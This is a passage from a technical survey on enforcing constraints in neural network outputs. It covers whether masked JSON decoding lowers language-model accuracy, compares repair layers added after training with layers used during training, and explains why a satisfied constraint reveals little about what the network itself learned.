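| Abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Abstracts | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| Names | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

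GrammarRL beat plain masking every time, by 9.8 points on average, but beam search was better at finding names at all three model sizes. Both rewards matter, because with the reverse reward alone, the 8B model's score on names fell to 59.7, well below its score without training.

Tuccio and colleagues also compared the 1B model with methods that generate ten weighted samples per input. On glosses, GrammarRL scored 55.4, plain masking 33.9, importance weighting 30.2 and sequential Monte Carlo 23.6. On abstracts, importance weighting beat GrammarRL, 44.2 to 40.0. The weighted methods also used extra scores for how well an output matched its input, so their poor results on glosses don't isolate the effect of correcting the proportions.

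GrammarRL changes the model to favour outputs with high rewards, rather than to recover the original model's proportions. A different grammar requires new training.

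## Whether constrained decoding makes answers worse

Masking changes how often a model produces each valid output, but most users just want to know whether a model gets more answers wrong when it has to write them as JSON. Studies published between 2024 and 2026 seem to disagree. Much of the disagreement arises because they compared different prompts and counted different outputs as correct.

### The 2024 finding

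Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave language models reasoning problems and varied how strictly the models had to format their answers. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of four names, joined together. In the strictest setting, the researchers switched on "JSON mode", which model providers offer for getting valid JSON. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

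| Model | GSM8K, free text | GSM8K, JSON mode | Last Letter, free text | Last Letter, JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 7.6 |

The order of the fields explains part of the loss. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't inform the answer. With a newer option that enforces a full schema, GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in free text, but did slightly better with the schema on Last Letter. JSON mode also helped with some classification tasks, where the model chooses from a list. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a medical diagnosis task rose from 41.6% to 84.9%.

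In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objects that the comparison changed the prompt as well as the decoding. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, list the fields or mention JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B. Constrained decoding scored 78% against 77% for unconstrained decoding on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects. Kurt works for .txt, a company that specialises in structured generation and so has an interest in the result, but the fault is visible in the prompt itself. The new Last Letter schema also required exactly four capital letters, which gives the decoder information about the answer as well as its format.

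### The prompt or the mask

Researchers can separate the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of masking by comparing a plain prompt, a prompt that asks for JSON, and the JSON prompt with masking. Reddy and colleagues did this with six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The 14B model got 76.0% right with the plain prompt, 70.8% when asked for JSON, and 47.6% with masking. Across the six models, asking for JSON lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 9 to 28.

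They attribute the loss to low feasible mass at forced tokens such as the opening brace, because everything the model writes next depends on this unusual beginning. Schall and de Melo's results in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* fit this account. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, often did better with constrained decoding, while instruction-tuned models often did worse on generation tasks.

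Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding as a remedy. The model first writes a draft without constraints, then writes the JSON record under the mask with the draft in its context. On GSM8K, this raised a 1B model's score from 15.2% to 39.0% and a 14B model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. The draft also makes the required tokens more likely. On MATH500, the 1B model's feasible mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

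However, the draft also gives the model a worked solution to copy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether feasible mass caused the improvement. When the draft was wrong, the final record was correct at most 3.3% of the time. The improvement also depends on length. On MATH500, the method raised a 1.5B model's score from 15.0% to 38.2%, but only from 14.0% to 17.4% when both methods each had a total of 600 tokens.

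Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, made a similar comparison but attributed the drop mainly to the prompt. They tested six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on maths, science and logic problems, with four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. About 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and correct answers turned wrong most often when the length changed most. This suggests that asking for a format changes how much reasoning the model writes out.

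Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did no worse on average when the prompt asked for a format. Masking did not hurt them in JSON either, but GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points when a grammar restricted it to XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suggest that the newer model's training in structured output covered JSON but did not carry over to other formats.

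### Long schemas and short token limits

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the loss depends on how much spare capacity a model has. The main test used 100 hard maths problems and a long JSON schema with fields for restating the problem, listing known values, choosing an approach, and solving and checking each step. A control prompt asked for the same content in prose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

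| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku did worse in JSON mostly because it ran out of tokens. It hit the 2,048-token limit in 49% of its JSON responses, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought its score up to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit, and raising it barely helped. Fan proposes that solving the problem and maintaining the JSON structure compete for the same capacity. With a short schema of one reasoning field and one answer field, both models did about as well as in free text. *The Format Tax* used fairly simple schemas, which may be why Haiku 4.5 lost nothing there.

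"Capacity" is hard to measure independently, since Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate in free text but reacted very differently to the long schema. That contrast is also uncertain, because Sonnet scored only 60% and 63% in two later reruns with the long schema. Fan attributes the lower scores to changes in the provider's service. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

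Fan also notes that Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Large losses may therefore occur only on problems that are hard for the model. Fan tested prompts, JSON mode and function calling but not masking with a grammar, so we can't tell from these results how much a mask adds to the loss.

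### Why masking can't lower a strict score

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't hurt if the model has finished its reasoning, the reasoning is the same with and without the mask, and the constraint allows the correct answer in the required format. Masking then divides the probability of that answer by the product of the feasible masses (the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step of the answer). This product is never more than 1, so the probability can't fall. If the model writes the correct record with probability 0.2, and its only formatting problem is that it starts with the required brace just 40% of the time, masking raises the probability to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

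The conclusion also holds when the software always takes the most probable token. If the unconstrained output is valid, the mask removes none of its tokens, so the masked output is identical. If the unconstrained output is invalid, it counts as wrong under strict scoring anyway.

Nguyen and colleagues tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt with and without the mask. On GSM8K and Last Letter, masking matched or beat free decoding for every model. But when a model reasoned in prose first, enforcing JSON on the answer usually changed little. For example, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% on Last Letter either way.

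Most of the gain came from rules about the content of the answer. When the mask also required exactly four letters, Llama's score rose to 71.0%. In one example, the reasoning correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but the unconstrained answer was "oya", while the answer with the four-letter rule was "oyaa". To get this benefit, a designer must know something about the answer in advance.

### Right answers in the wrong format

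A strict score counts a correct answer as a failure if it isn't in the required format, which can make masking look extremely helpful. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% without the mask and 86.7% with it, because only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs could be parsed as the required JSON. Nguyen and colleagues rejected JSON inside a Markdown code block, for example, even though many programs accept it. They acknowledge that if such an output should count as correct, the constraint must allow it too. Otherwise the mask may remove correct answers, and the proof no longer applies.

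An invented example shows how masking can help and hurt at the same time. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it reasons in prose, but only 50% of the time when it writes JSON from the first token. With a plain prompt, it always uses prose. When the prompt asks for JSON, it writes JSON only some of the time, and adding the mask makes it do so every time.

| Outputs in JSON without the mask | Correct in any format | Correct and valid | Correct and valid with the mask |
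|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 68% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 78.5% | 2.5% | 50% |

In the middle row, masking raises the strict score from 20% to 50%, as the proof implies. But accuracy falls from 68% to 50% if the answers are graded by a person who can read either format.

The table also shows why researchers could attribute the loss to the prompt in one study and to the mask in another. Going from a plain prompt to masked JSON always lowers the score by 30 points here. If the model fully complies with the request for JSON, the prompt causes the whole loss. If it complies only 5% of the time, the prompt causes 1.5 points of the loss and the mask causes 28.5.

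The MATH500 results from Reddy and colleagues fit this pattern. The 14B model, prompted for JSON without masking, got 70.8% of the answers right when any format was accepted, but 47.0% in a separate comparison that counted only valid records. With masking, it scored 47.6%. By this stricter measure, masking did at least as well as prompting for five of the six models and was 0.4 points worse for the sixth. Lee and colleagues also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Without masking, 57.3% of the outputs in their study were correct, although only 55.7% were valid.

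The exception is the 14B model in the study by Reddy and colleagues, which scored 91.1% on GSM8K with prompting and 86.4% with masking, both under strict scoring. The proof rules out a real drop of this kind if the prompt is the same and the mask allows every output that the scorer accepts, so one of those conditions probably failed.

### When the mask covers the reasoning

The proof also assumes that the mask does not affect the model's reasoning. A mask applied from the first token prevents the model from reasoning in prose before the opening brace, even when that reasoning would have led to the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the mask could then either raise or lower accuracy.

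In their experiments on Last Letter, Qwen3 1.7B scored 9.8% when it had to reason inside a masked JSON record, but 65.2% when it reasoned in prose and the mask applied only to the answer. For Qwen3.5 27B, the scores were 93.3% and 95.7%. Forcing Qwen3.5 4B to begin with "Let's think step by step", a constraint meant to encourage reasoning, lowered its score on recent competition problems by 6.6 points.

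Constrained decoding harms answers most when the format leaves no room for reasoning. *CRANE* (2025) explains why this limits a model, even with an ideal decoding method. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model must finish the calculation within a few passes. If it can write out its reasoning, each new token adds a pass that can build on the earlier ones.

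Lee and colleagues summarise the formal result that a model with a finite set of permitted outputs and no reasoning tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that fixed-depth circuits can solve. The result does not cover grammars that allow infinitely many outputs, such as one for JSON records with a text field for reasoning. The method in *CRANE* lets the model reason freely and constrains only the parts that need a fixed format. It outperformed both unconstrained and fully constrained generation for every model tested.

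In Fan's experiments, GPT-4o got 56.3% of the hard maths problems right in free text but only 17.0% when the JSON record had only a field for the answer. Adding a reasoning field raised its score to 58.7%.

### Reason first, then constrain

Despite their different explanations, these studies support the same advice: let the model reason freely, then constrain the answer. There are three common ways to do this:

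- Make two calls, one to solve the problem and one to put the answer into the required format. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and reduced it in 2. It roughly doubles the number of tokens.
- Turn on the model's thinking mode, so that it reasons before writing the visible answer. This improved accuracy in 43 of the 72 combinations but reduced it in 11.
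- Start the mask partway through a single response, for example when the model would otherwise have stopped. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

If the reasoning and the answer have to go into one JSON record, the reasoning field should come before the answer field. The record should have few other fields, and the token limit should be high enough for the model to complete it.

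Rewriting an answer can also introduce errors. Reddy and colleagues tested four models and found that 16% to 27% of correct drafts led to a wrong final answer. Comparing the draft's answer with the final one can catch these errors.

To find out whether masking hurts a particular application, a developer should run the same questions and prompt with and without the mask. A third run, with a prompt that doesn't ask for the format, shows whether asking for it lowers accuracy. The developer should grade every output separately for whether it is valid and whether the answer is correct, regardless of format.

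For the invented model that writes JSON 40% of the time, 100 questions would give these results:

| Output | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and valid | 20 | 50 |
| Correct but invalid | 48 | 0 |
| Wrong but valid | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong and invalid | 12 | 0 |

With the mask, the violation rate falls from 60% to zero, but the number of wrong answers that pass the format check rises from 20 to 50.

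## Adding the solver afterwards or training with it: direct comparisons

A designer can add a step that enforces the constraints, such as a projection, to an already trained network or train the network with the step in place. Training with the step takes more computation and requires access to the weights, so it is worth doing only if it improves the outputs.

A fair test uses the same network, data and constraint-enforcing step, and changes only whether the step was present during training. Few experiments do exactly this. In those that come close, the benefit of training with the step ranges from nothing measurable to a tenfold reduction in error.

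### Paths across a map

Konathala and colleagues ran the most complete test, using their CASPER layer on the Warcraft maps. They trained the network with and without the layer, and tested each version with and without it. They also trained one version without the penalty on the distance between raw and adjusted probabilities.

| Layer in training | Layer at prediction | Valid, 12×12 | Optimal, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 | Optimal, 30×30 |
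|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Yes | No | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| No | Yes | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| Yes, without the distance penalty | Yes | 100% | 77.5% | 100% | 11.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from using the layer at prediction time. Training with it as well adds 0.4 points on the small maps and 0.6 on the large ones, less than the variation between training runs. Without the layer, the network that had trained with it produced valid paths about as rarely as an ordinary network.

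The layer's gradients may explain this. In the earlier colour example, the layer averages yellow's probability of 0.3 with another colour's 0.5 and puts yellow slightly ahead, at 0.405. If the loss is the negative logarithm of yellow's adjusted probability, its gradient with respect to that probability has a magnitude of 1/0.405, or about 2.5. The adjusted probability depends equally on both raw probabilities, so the gradient for each is about 1.2 in magnitude, and training raises the wrong colour's probability as much as yellow's.

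The distance penalty corrects this by pushing yellow up and the other colour down, each in proportion to the 0.105 by which the layer moved it. A network trained without the layer doesn't have this problem, because its loss applies directly to the raw probability of yellow.

### Power dispatch and portfolios

*T-SKM-Net* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a layer for linear constraints both ways, added after training and used during training. The layer first moves the prediction to the nearest point that satisfies the equations. It then repeatedly picks a few of the inequalities at random, finds the one the prediction violates most, and moves the prediction just far enough to satisfy it while keeping the equations satisfied. The result may not be the nearest valid point, but the average distance moved is provably at most √5 (about 2.2) times the shortest possible.

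The main task was power dispatch on a standard test grid with 118 nodes. The network had to choose generator outputs that minimise cost, balance supply and demand at every node, and keep every line within its capacity. All versions with the layer satisfied the constraints to within 0.001.

| Version | Average optimality gap | Largest optimality gap | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer added afterwards | 0.00010% | 0.0025% | 4.3 ms |
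| Trained with the layer | 0.00007% | 0.0020% | 5.6 ms |
| Trained with the layer and a penalty on the raw output | 0.00005% | 0.0008% | 5.3 ms |

Training with the layer and the penalty cut the largest gap by two thirds, but most of that reduction appeared only when the penalty was added. The experiment doesn't include a network trained with the penalty alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain requires the layer. The gaps are also tiny. On a fuel bill of $1 million, the largest would cost $25 with the layer added afterwards and $8 when training used both the layer and the penalty.

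In a second task, the network divided money among stocks, with at least half going to a chosen group of technology companies. The ratio of return to risk was 2.93 with the layer added afterwards and 3.02 with joint training. On a set of quadratic optimisation problems with 100 variables, the two versions were practically equal. With 30 inequalities, for example, the objective was −14.05 with the layer added afterwards and −14.04 with joint training (lower is better). A conventional solver reached −16.33, so both networks fell about 14% short.

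"Joint training" can also mean using the layer for only part of training. Zhu and colleagues often switch it on only for the last 10% to 20%.

### A tenfold difference

The earlier Πnet experiment is the clearest case for training with the solver step. After about eight seconds of training each, the network trained through the projection had an average shortfall about ten times smaller than the network projected only at test time. Grontas and colleagues cut the first network's shortfall by another two thirds, to 0.0007, by training it for 50 seconds, but neither more training nor more tuning improved the second.

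The paper explains the difference with a small example. A network must choose a number y to minimise an objective, subject to the rule that y is at most x. The best value overall is x + 2, but the best permitted value is x − 2. If x is 10, a network trained without the rule learns to predict 12, and projection changes this to 10, although the best permitted answer is 8. More training only reinforces the prediction of 12, so the final answer stays at 10.

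They also give an example in which training without constraints has no solution. The same is true for the two generators. Their cost, 10a + 30b, falls without limit as both outputs become more negative, so a network trained only to minimise cost never converges. Projection can still give the right answer here. A raw prediction of (−1000, −3000) projects to (60, 40), the cheapest valid schedule, because the network has moved in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. But training that never converges is hard to rely on, so designers usually add a penalty to prevent it, as Grontas and colleagues did in their experiment.

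The Πnet problems and the quadratic problems in *T-SKM-Net* both have 100 variables and linear constraints, but only the Πnet problems show a large benefit. Their objective is not convex, so the nearest valid point may be a worse guide to the best one. The 14% shortfall in the *T-SKM-Net* test may also hide a difference that would appear with a better network.

### How the repair takes over the work

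Several methods for curved constraints, including ENFORCE and SnareNet (a 2026 repair layer), train through multiple repair steps. Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026), in *Only Project Once*, argue that this gives the network too little reason to satisfy the constraints itself. They write the usual training loss as

f(ỹ) + w_d · ‖ŷ − ỹ‖² + w_c · ‖c(ỹ)‖²

where ŷ is the raw prediction, ỹ the repaired one, f the objective and c the violation of each constraint. The weights w_d and w_c are fixed.

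If the repair succeeds, c(ỹ) is close to zero and the last term disappears, however badly the raw prediction violated the constraints. Only the distance term then pulls the raw prediction towards the feasible set, and its weight doesn't depend on how hard the repair is. Similarly, in the earlier generator example, training through the projection found the cheapest schedule while the raw prediction still added up to 105 MW.

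Relying on the repair step to enforce the constraints may be harmless when they are linear, because a projection can correct even a large violation. But if the constraints are strongly curved, a repair that starts far from the feasible set may fail to converge. The training loss then penalizes the remaining violation at a fixed weight, so training may lower the objective by leaving some constraints violated.

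### The projection-adaptive loss

Aebersold and colleagues propose using just one repair step during training, with no gradients passing through it. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The network makes a raw prediction ŷ, and the program computes its objective value and violations.
2. One repair step produces ỹ.
3. The program updates the network using a loss on the raw prediction:

   f(ŷ) + w₁c₁(ŷ) + … + w_K c_K(ŷ) + w_d · ‖ỹ − ŷ‖

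4. The program measures R_k, the violation of each constraint k that remains after the repair step, and adjusts that constraint's weight:

   w_k ← max(0, w_k + γ · min(log₁₀(R_k / τ), D))

Here τ is the tolerance, γ sets how fast the weights change, and D limits how much a weight can grow in one round. The same rule adjusts w_d according to how far the repair step moved the prediction. At prediction time, the system can take up to ten repair steps.

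This adaptive penalty grows when the repair step can't fix a violation, whereas an ordinary one grows when the raw prediction breaks a rule. In the two-generator example, if the balance is a + b = 100, one projection step corrects any error, so the weight on this constraint stays at zero. Only the distance term then trains the network to get closer to meeting the constraint.

In the earlier example of power lost along A's line, one repair step cut the shortfall from 2.5 MW to 0.0015 MW, which is still 15 times a tolerance of 0.0001 MW. The base-10 logarithm of 15 is about 1.2, above the default cap of 1, so with γ at 0.01 the weight rises by 0.01. It keeps rising until the raw schedule is only about 0.6 MW short, which a single step can repair to within the tolerance. The weight then falls again, and training puts more emphasis on reducing cost.

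The user receives the repaired prediction, but the loss uses the raw prediction's objective value because gradients passing through the repair lose most of their strength in directions that lead into or out of the feasible set. When the researchers used the repaired prediction's objective on a toy problem, the gradient was about 10,000 times weaker and training stalled near its starting point. Switching to the repaired prediction's objective halfway through training did no harm. The researchers suggest that ENFORCE and SnareNet avoid the problem because neither applies the full repair early in training.

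### Six synthetic tests

Aebersold and colleagues compared their method with a network that was trained with adaptive penalties and used the same repair procedure only at prediction time. Both produced valid outputs almost 100% of the time on all six tests. The table shows their objective values, where the best possible value is 0 on every test.

| Main difficulty | Repair added afterwards | Projection-adaptive loss |
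|---|---|---|
| One curved equation | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Inequalities and a non-convex objective | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Objective much steeper in some directions than others | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two groups of variables that constrain each other | 19.47 | 0.00 |
| Only one valid answer for each input | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 90 constraints | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Nearly all of the gap between the averages, 3.32 and 0.01, comes from one test, so the gap is usually smaller than they suggest. The tie on the fifth test is expected, because that test has only one valid answer and repairing afterwards can't give a poor one.

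Something about the penalty training itself probably caused most of the failure on the fourth test, where the network with repair added afterwards scored 19.47. The researchers conclude that this network did badly because its training had not taken the repair into account, but the two networks also trained with different losses. In another experiment, the researchers switched off all the penalty weights in their own method, so the network minimised the objective alone and the repair played no part in its training. Even so, its worst score on any of the six tests was 0.93.

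This second experiment is also the fairer comparison, because the only difference is whether the weights were on:

| | Weights on | Weights off |
|---|---|---|
| Worst objective value on any test | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Lowest share of valid final outputs on any test | 100% | 99% |
| Average size of the largest raw violation | 0.06 | 1.19 |

With the weights off, the raw violations were about 20 times larger, yet the repair still made at least 99% of the final outputs valid. The final violation rate therefore hardly shows that validity now depended almost entirely on the repair. The difference is visible in the objective value, which got worse.

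Training through several repair steps can also give good answers. ENFORCE came within 0.01 of the best objective value on the five tests it could handle. The main advantages of the new loss are that it needs less computation per training step than the other projection methods and works better on difficult constraints.

### Engineering cases and extreme curvature

The three engineering cases are closer to real use, and adding the repair afterwards failed differently in each:

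- **Aircraft design.** Both methods always gave valid designs, but the average objective was −0.038 with the projection-adaptive loss and −0.026 with repair added afterwards (lower is better). A conventional solver reached −0.037.
- **Arranging buildings for pedestrian wind comfort.** The objective values were nearly equal, but repair added afterwards gave valid plans less often. With the projection-adaptive loss, 98% were valid.
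- **Power flow with 576 constraints.** None of the outputs was valid with repair added afterwards, and the largest violation averaged 0.38. With the projection-adaptive loss it averaged 0.0015, compared with 0.0053 for DC3, and training took under four hours instead of almost ten.

In the first two cases, checking the constraints meant running large neural networks that simulate physics. ENFORCE and FSNet ran out of memory in both, even when training on one example at a time. SnareNet could train with small batches on the aircraft task but failed on the wind task.

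Another experiment used a constraint shaped like a sine wave, with adjustable curvature. At a curvature of 10,000, the projection-adaptive loss gave valid outputs practically 100% of the time, compared with 78% for repair added afterwards. However, its average objective was worse, at 2.69 compared with 0.56. Loosening the training tolerance τ from 0.0001 to 0.01 improved the objective to 1.23 and still left 99.2% of outputs valid. On constraints this difficult, a designer may have to give up some quality to get valid outputs reliably.

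### Why the results differ

Training with the repair helps most when the repair has a large effect on the result. In power dispatch, a network without a repair layer was already within 0.0004% of the optimal cost on average. It missed the balance equations by up to 0.3, far above the tolerance, but correcting this barely changed the cost, so joint training had little left to improve.

The comparison also depends on whether the network learns from correct answers or only from an objective. Correct answers always satisfy the constraints, so a network that learns to match them also moves towards the feasible set. Min and Azizan prove that projecting a prediction onto a convex set never moves it farther from a valid target. Adding this projection after training is therefore safe when the network learns from correct answers, and the correction gets smaller as the network improves. The proof doesn't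 cover CASPER's choices between discrete values, but CASPER's network also learned from labelled paths, which may be why joint training added so little.

A network trained only on an objective has no valid target to move towards. Better training can move its outputs farther from the feasible set, as in the example where it learned to predict 12. Penalties limit this, but the Πnet experiment shows that projecting the network's output may still give a poor answer.

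The distance a repair moves an output is therefore an incomplete warning sign of a poor answer. The long move from (−1000, −3000) ended at the best answer. With the generators, (40, 61) is only 1 MW over the required total, but the nearest valid schedule, (40, 60), is the most expensive one. To find out whether the repair is making answers worse, a designer has to compare the final answers with the best ones.

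### Choosing between them

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. **Time a conventional solver.** If it meets the time limit, use it to produce the answer. A network may still be needed to read the input or forecast demand.
2. **If nobody can change the network's weights, add the repair afterwards.** Projection suits linear and other convex constraints. For rules about labels, use a layer such as CASPER if the rules compile, or a search if they don't. Curved constraints need repeated repair steps and a final check, because the steps may not converge.
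3. **Even with access to the weights, try the repair on the finished network first.** Run it on a few hundred typical inputs and compare the results with a solver's answers. The solver can take hours, since this happens before the system goes into use. For tasks without an objective, compare the results with correct labels instead.
4. **If the loss of quality is acceptable, stop there.** This is most likely when the network learned from correct answers. If the answers are valid but often wrong, as on the large Warcraft maps, a more accurate network will probably help more than joint training.
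5. **If the loss is too expensive, continue training with the repair.** For linear or convex constraints, switch the layer on late in training and keep a penalty on the raw output. Zhu and colleagues found that this penalty also reduces the number of repair steps, which helps when time is short. For constraints that are strongly curved or slow to evaluate, the projection-adaptive loss is the better choice, provided that the program can compute their gradients.
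6. **If even one poor answer would be very expensive, check quality as well as validity.** An electricity operator could compare each schedule with the solver's answer to a similar recent case, and call the solver again whenever the network's schedule costs, say, 5% more. With the two generators at 100 MW, this would catch the valid schedule that costs 2,200 instead of 1,800.

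## What a satisfied constraint shows about the network

Call the network f and the enforcing step R, which may be a projection, a logical layer, a mask or a solver. Suppose that for every input x and every raw prediction y, R returns a point in the feasible set C(x). The network's output f(x) is one possible y, so

R(f(x), x) ∈ C(x) for every x

This is the whole proof that the system satisfies the constraint. It uses a property of R and assumes nothing about f, so it also holds for a network with random weights or one that gives the same output for every input. With the two generators and a demand of 100 MW, projection turns the raw prediction (−37, 912) into the valid output (40, 60).

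Perfect validity after R is therefore no evidence that the network has learned the rule, because the final violation rate is zero whether or not it has. Running more test cases doesn't help.

The argument is weaker when R can fail. DiffSlack's repair steps, for instance, may not converge if the raw prediction is too far from the feasible set, so a low final violation rate shows that most raw predictions were close enough to repair. Being close enough can still be a loose requirement. When Aebersold and colleagues switched off their penalty weights, the repair still made nearly all outputs valid.

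### What the guarantee is good for

The guarantee is enough for many purposes. A grid operator needs the released schedule to balance, and it doesn't matter whether the network or the projection balanced it. The guarantee also holds for unfamiliar inputs, as long as R receives the right constraints. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* about systems in which a network identifies what is in an image and a program derives the answer. If users need only accurate and valid answers, it doesn't matter whether the network identified the right things.

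The guarantee leaves several questions open:

- Is the output correct? A valid schedule may still be the most expensive one.
- Does it satisfy constraints that nobody gave to R? If generator A can change its output by only 10 MW per hour, going from (40, 60) to (60, 40) within an hour breaks that limit, although both schedules are valid.
- How accurate is the system on unfamiliar inputs? The outputs stay valid, so the violation rate gives no warning if accuracy collapses.
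- What does the network do without R? Training with CASPER, for example, barely changed how often the network found valid paths without the layer.
- Why did the system give this output? A schedule may be cheap because the network learned which generator costs less, or because the projection happened to land there.

### Proofs about the network itself

A verifier's proof depends on the network's weights. Most useful properties would no longer hold if someone replaced the weights with random numbers, so the proof shows something about what the network computes.

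A proof that a network satisfies a constraint covers only the stated property and the stated inputs. Take the rule that a cruise control network must brake fully whenever the gap to the car in front is below 30 metres. A network that always brakes fully satisfies this rule, and a verifier would correctly confirm it, although the car would never move. The proof doesn't show that the network distinguishes short gaps from long ones. To exclude this network, the designer would have to verify a second property, such as never braking on an empty road.

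### Measuring the network's own contribution

Other measurements do depend on what the network has learned, though each has a blind spot.

| Measurement | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw violation rate | How often the network breaks the rule on its own | The size of the violations |
| Average distance moved by the repair | How far raw predictions are from valid ones | Short moves that make the answer much worse |
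| Share of outputs changed | How often users get something other than the network's own answer | The reason for the change, since some layers also alter valid outputs |
| Feasible mass | How much probability a language model gave to the allowed tokens | Whether the model misunderstands the format or just prefers another |
| Accuracy with the step removed | How often the network's own answer is right | Networks that are useful only together with the step |
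| Accuracy of a random or constant network behind the same step | How much of the score the step can produce alone | Better constants that nobody tried |

The last measurement is a control in which a random network picks each generator's output uniformly between 0 and 60 MW, and a projection then corrects the schedule. When demand is 100 MW, this produces the cheapest schedule whenever A's raw output exceeds B's by at least 20 MW, which happens 22% of the time. A trained network that finds the cheapest schedule 25% of the time has therefore learned very little, though without the control 25% might look respectable because the problem has infinitely many valid answers.

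For language models, the feasible masses give an estimate of how often the output would be valid without the mask. They are best measured with a prompt that asks for the format. Otherwise, a model that can write the record may get a low estimate because it tends to begin with a sentence.

### Two networks with the same final answers

In this invented example, demand is 80, 90, 100 or 110 MW, and in the cheapest schedule A always supplies 60 MW and B supplies the rest. Network 1 has learned this schedule, with one small error. Network 2 ignores its input and always predicts 200 MW for A and −100 MW for B.

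| Demand | Network 1, raw | Network 2, raw | Both after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | (60, 20) | (200, −100) | (60, 20) |
| 90 MW | (60, 30) | (200, −100) | (60, 30) |
| 100 MW | (61, 40) | (200, −100) | (60, 40) |
| 110 MW | (60, 50) | (200, −100) | (60, 50) |

The final schedules are identical, so no test of the finished system on these demands can tell the networks apart. The measurements that look at the raw predictions can:

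| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate after projection | 0% | 0% |
| Cheapest schedule after projection | 100% | 100% |
| Raw violation rate | 25% | 100% |
| Outputs changed by the projection | 25% | 100% |
| Average distance moved | 0.25 MW | 195 MW |
| Cheapest schedule without projection | 75% | 0% |

Network 2 is also the constant network one would look for in a control experiment. Its perfect final score shows that the projection can do everything this task requires except identify the cheaper generator.

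Which network is more useful depends on how the predictions are used and whether the constraints change. If another team plans fuel deliveries from the raw predictions, network 1 is nearly right and network 2 is useless. If an upgrade raises A's limit to 80 MW, network 2 does better. At a demand of 100 MW, its prediction then projects to the new optimum, (80, 20), which costs 1,400 per hour, while network 1's prediction projects to (60.5, 39.5), which costs 1,790. Anyone who plans to change or remove the projection needs to know if the network contributes little, though that is not necessarily a fault in the system.

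### Right labels from wrong concepts

Some systems combine a network that identifies *concepts*, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", with a fixed program that derives a label from them, such as "stop". The training data usually contain only the labels, because labelling every concept is expensive. The network can therefore learn the wrong concepts while the system still produces the right labels. This is called a reasoning shortcut. The measurements above cannot detect it if they use only the labels and the rules.

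The simplest example is the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose that a network looks at pictures of two bits and reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True bits | Network's reading | Correct label | Label from the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

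The network gets every label right even though it gets every bit wrong. Its raw violation rate is zero, so there is nothing to repair. More labelled pairs wouldn't help, because the table already covers every possible input.

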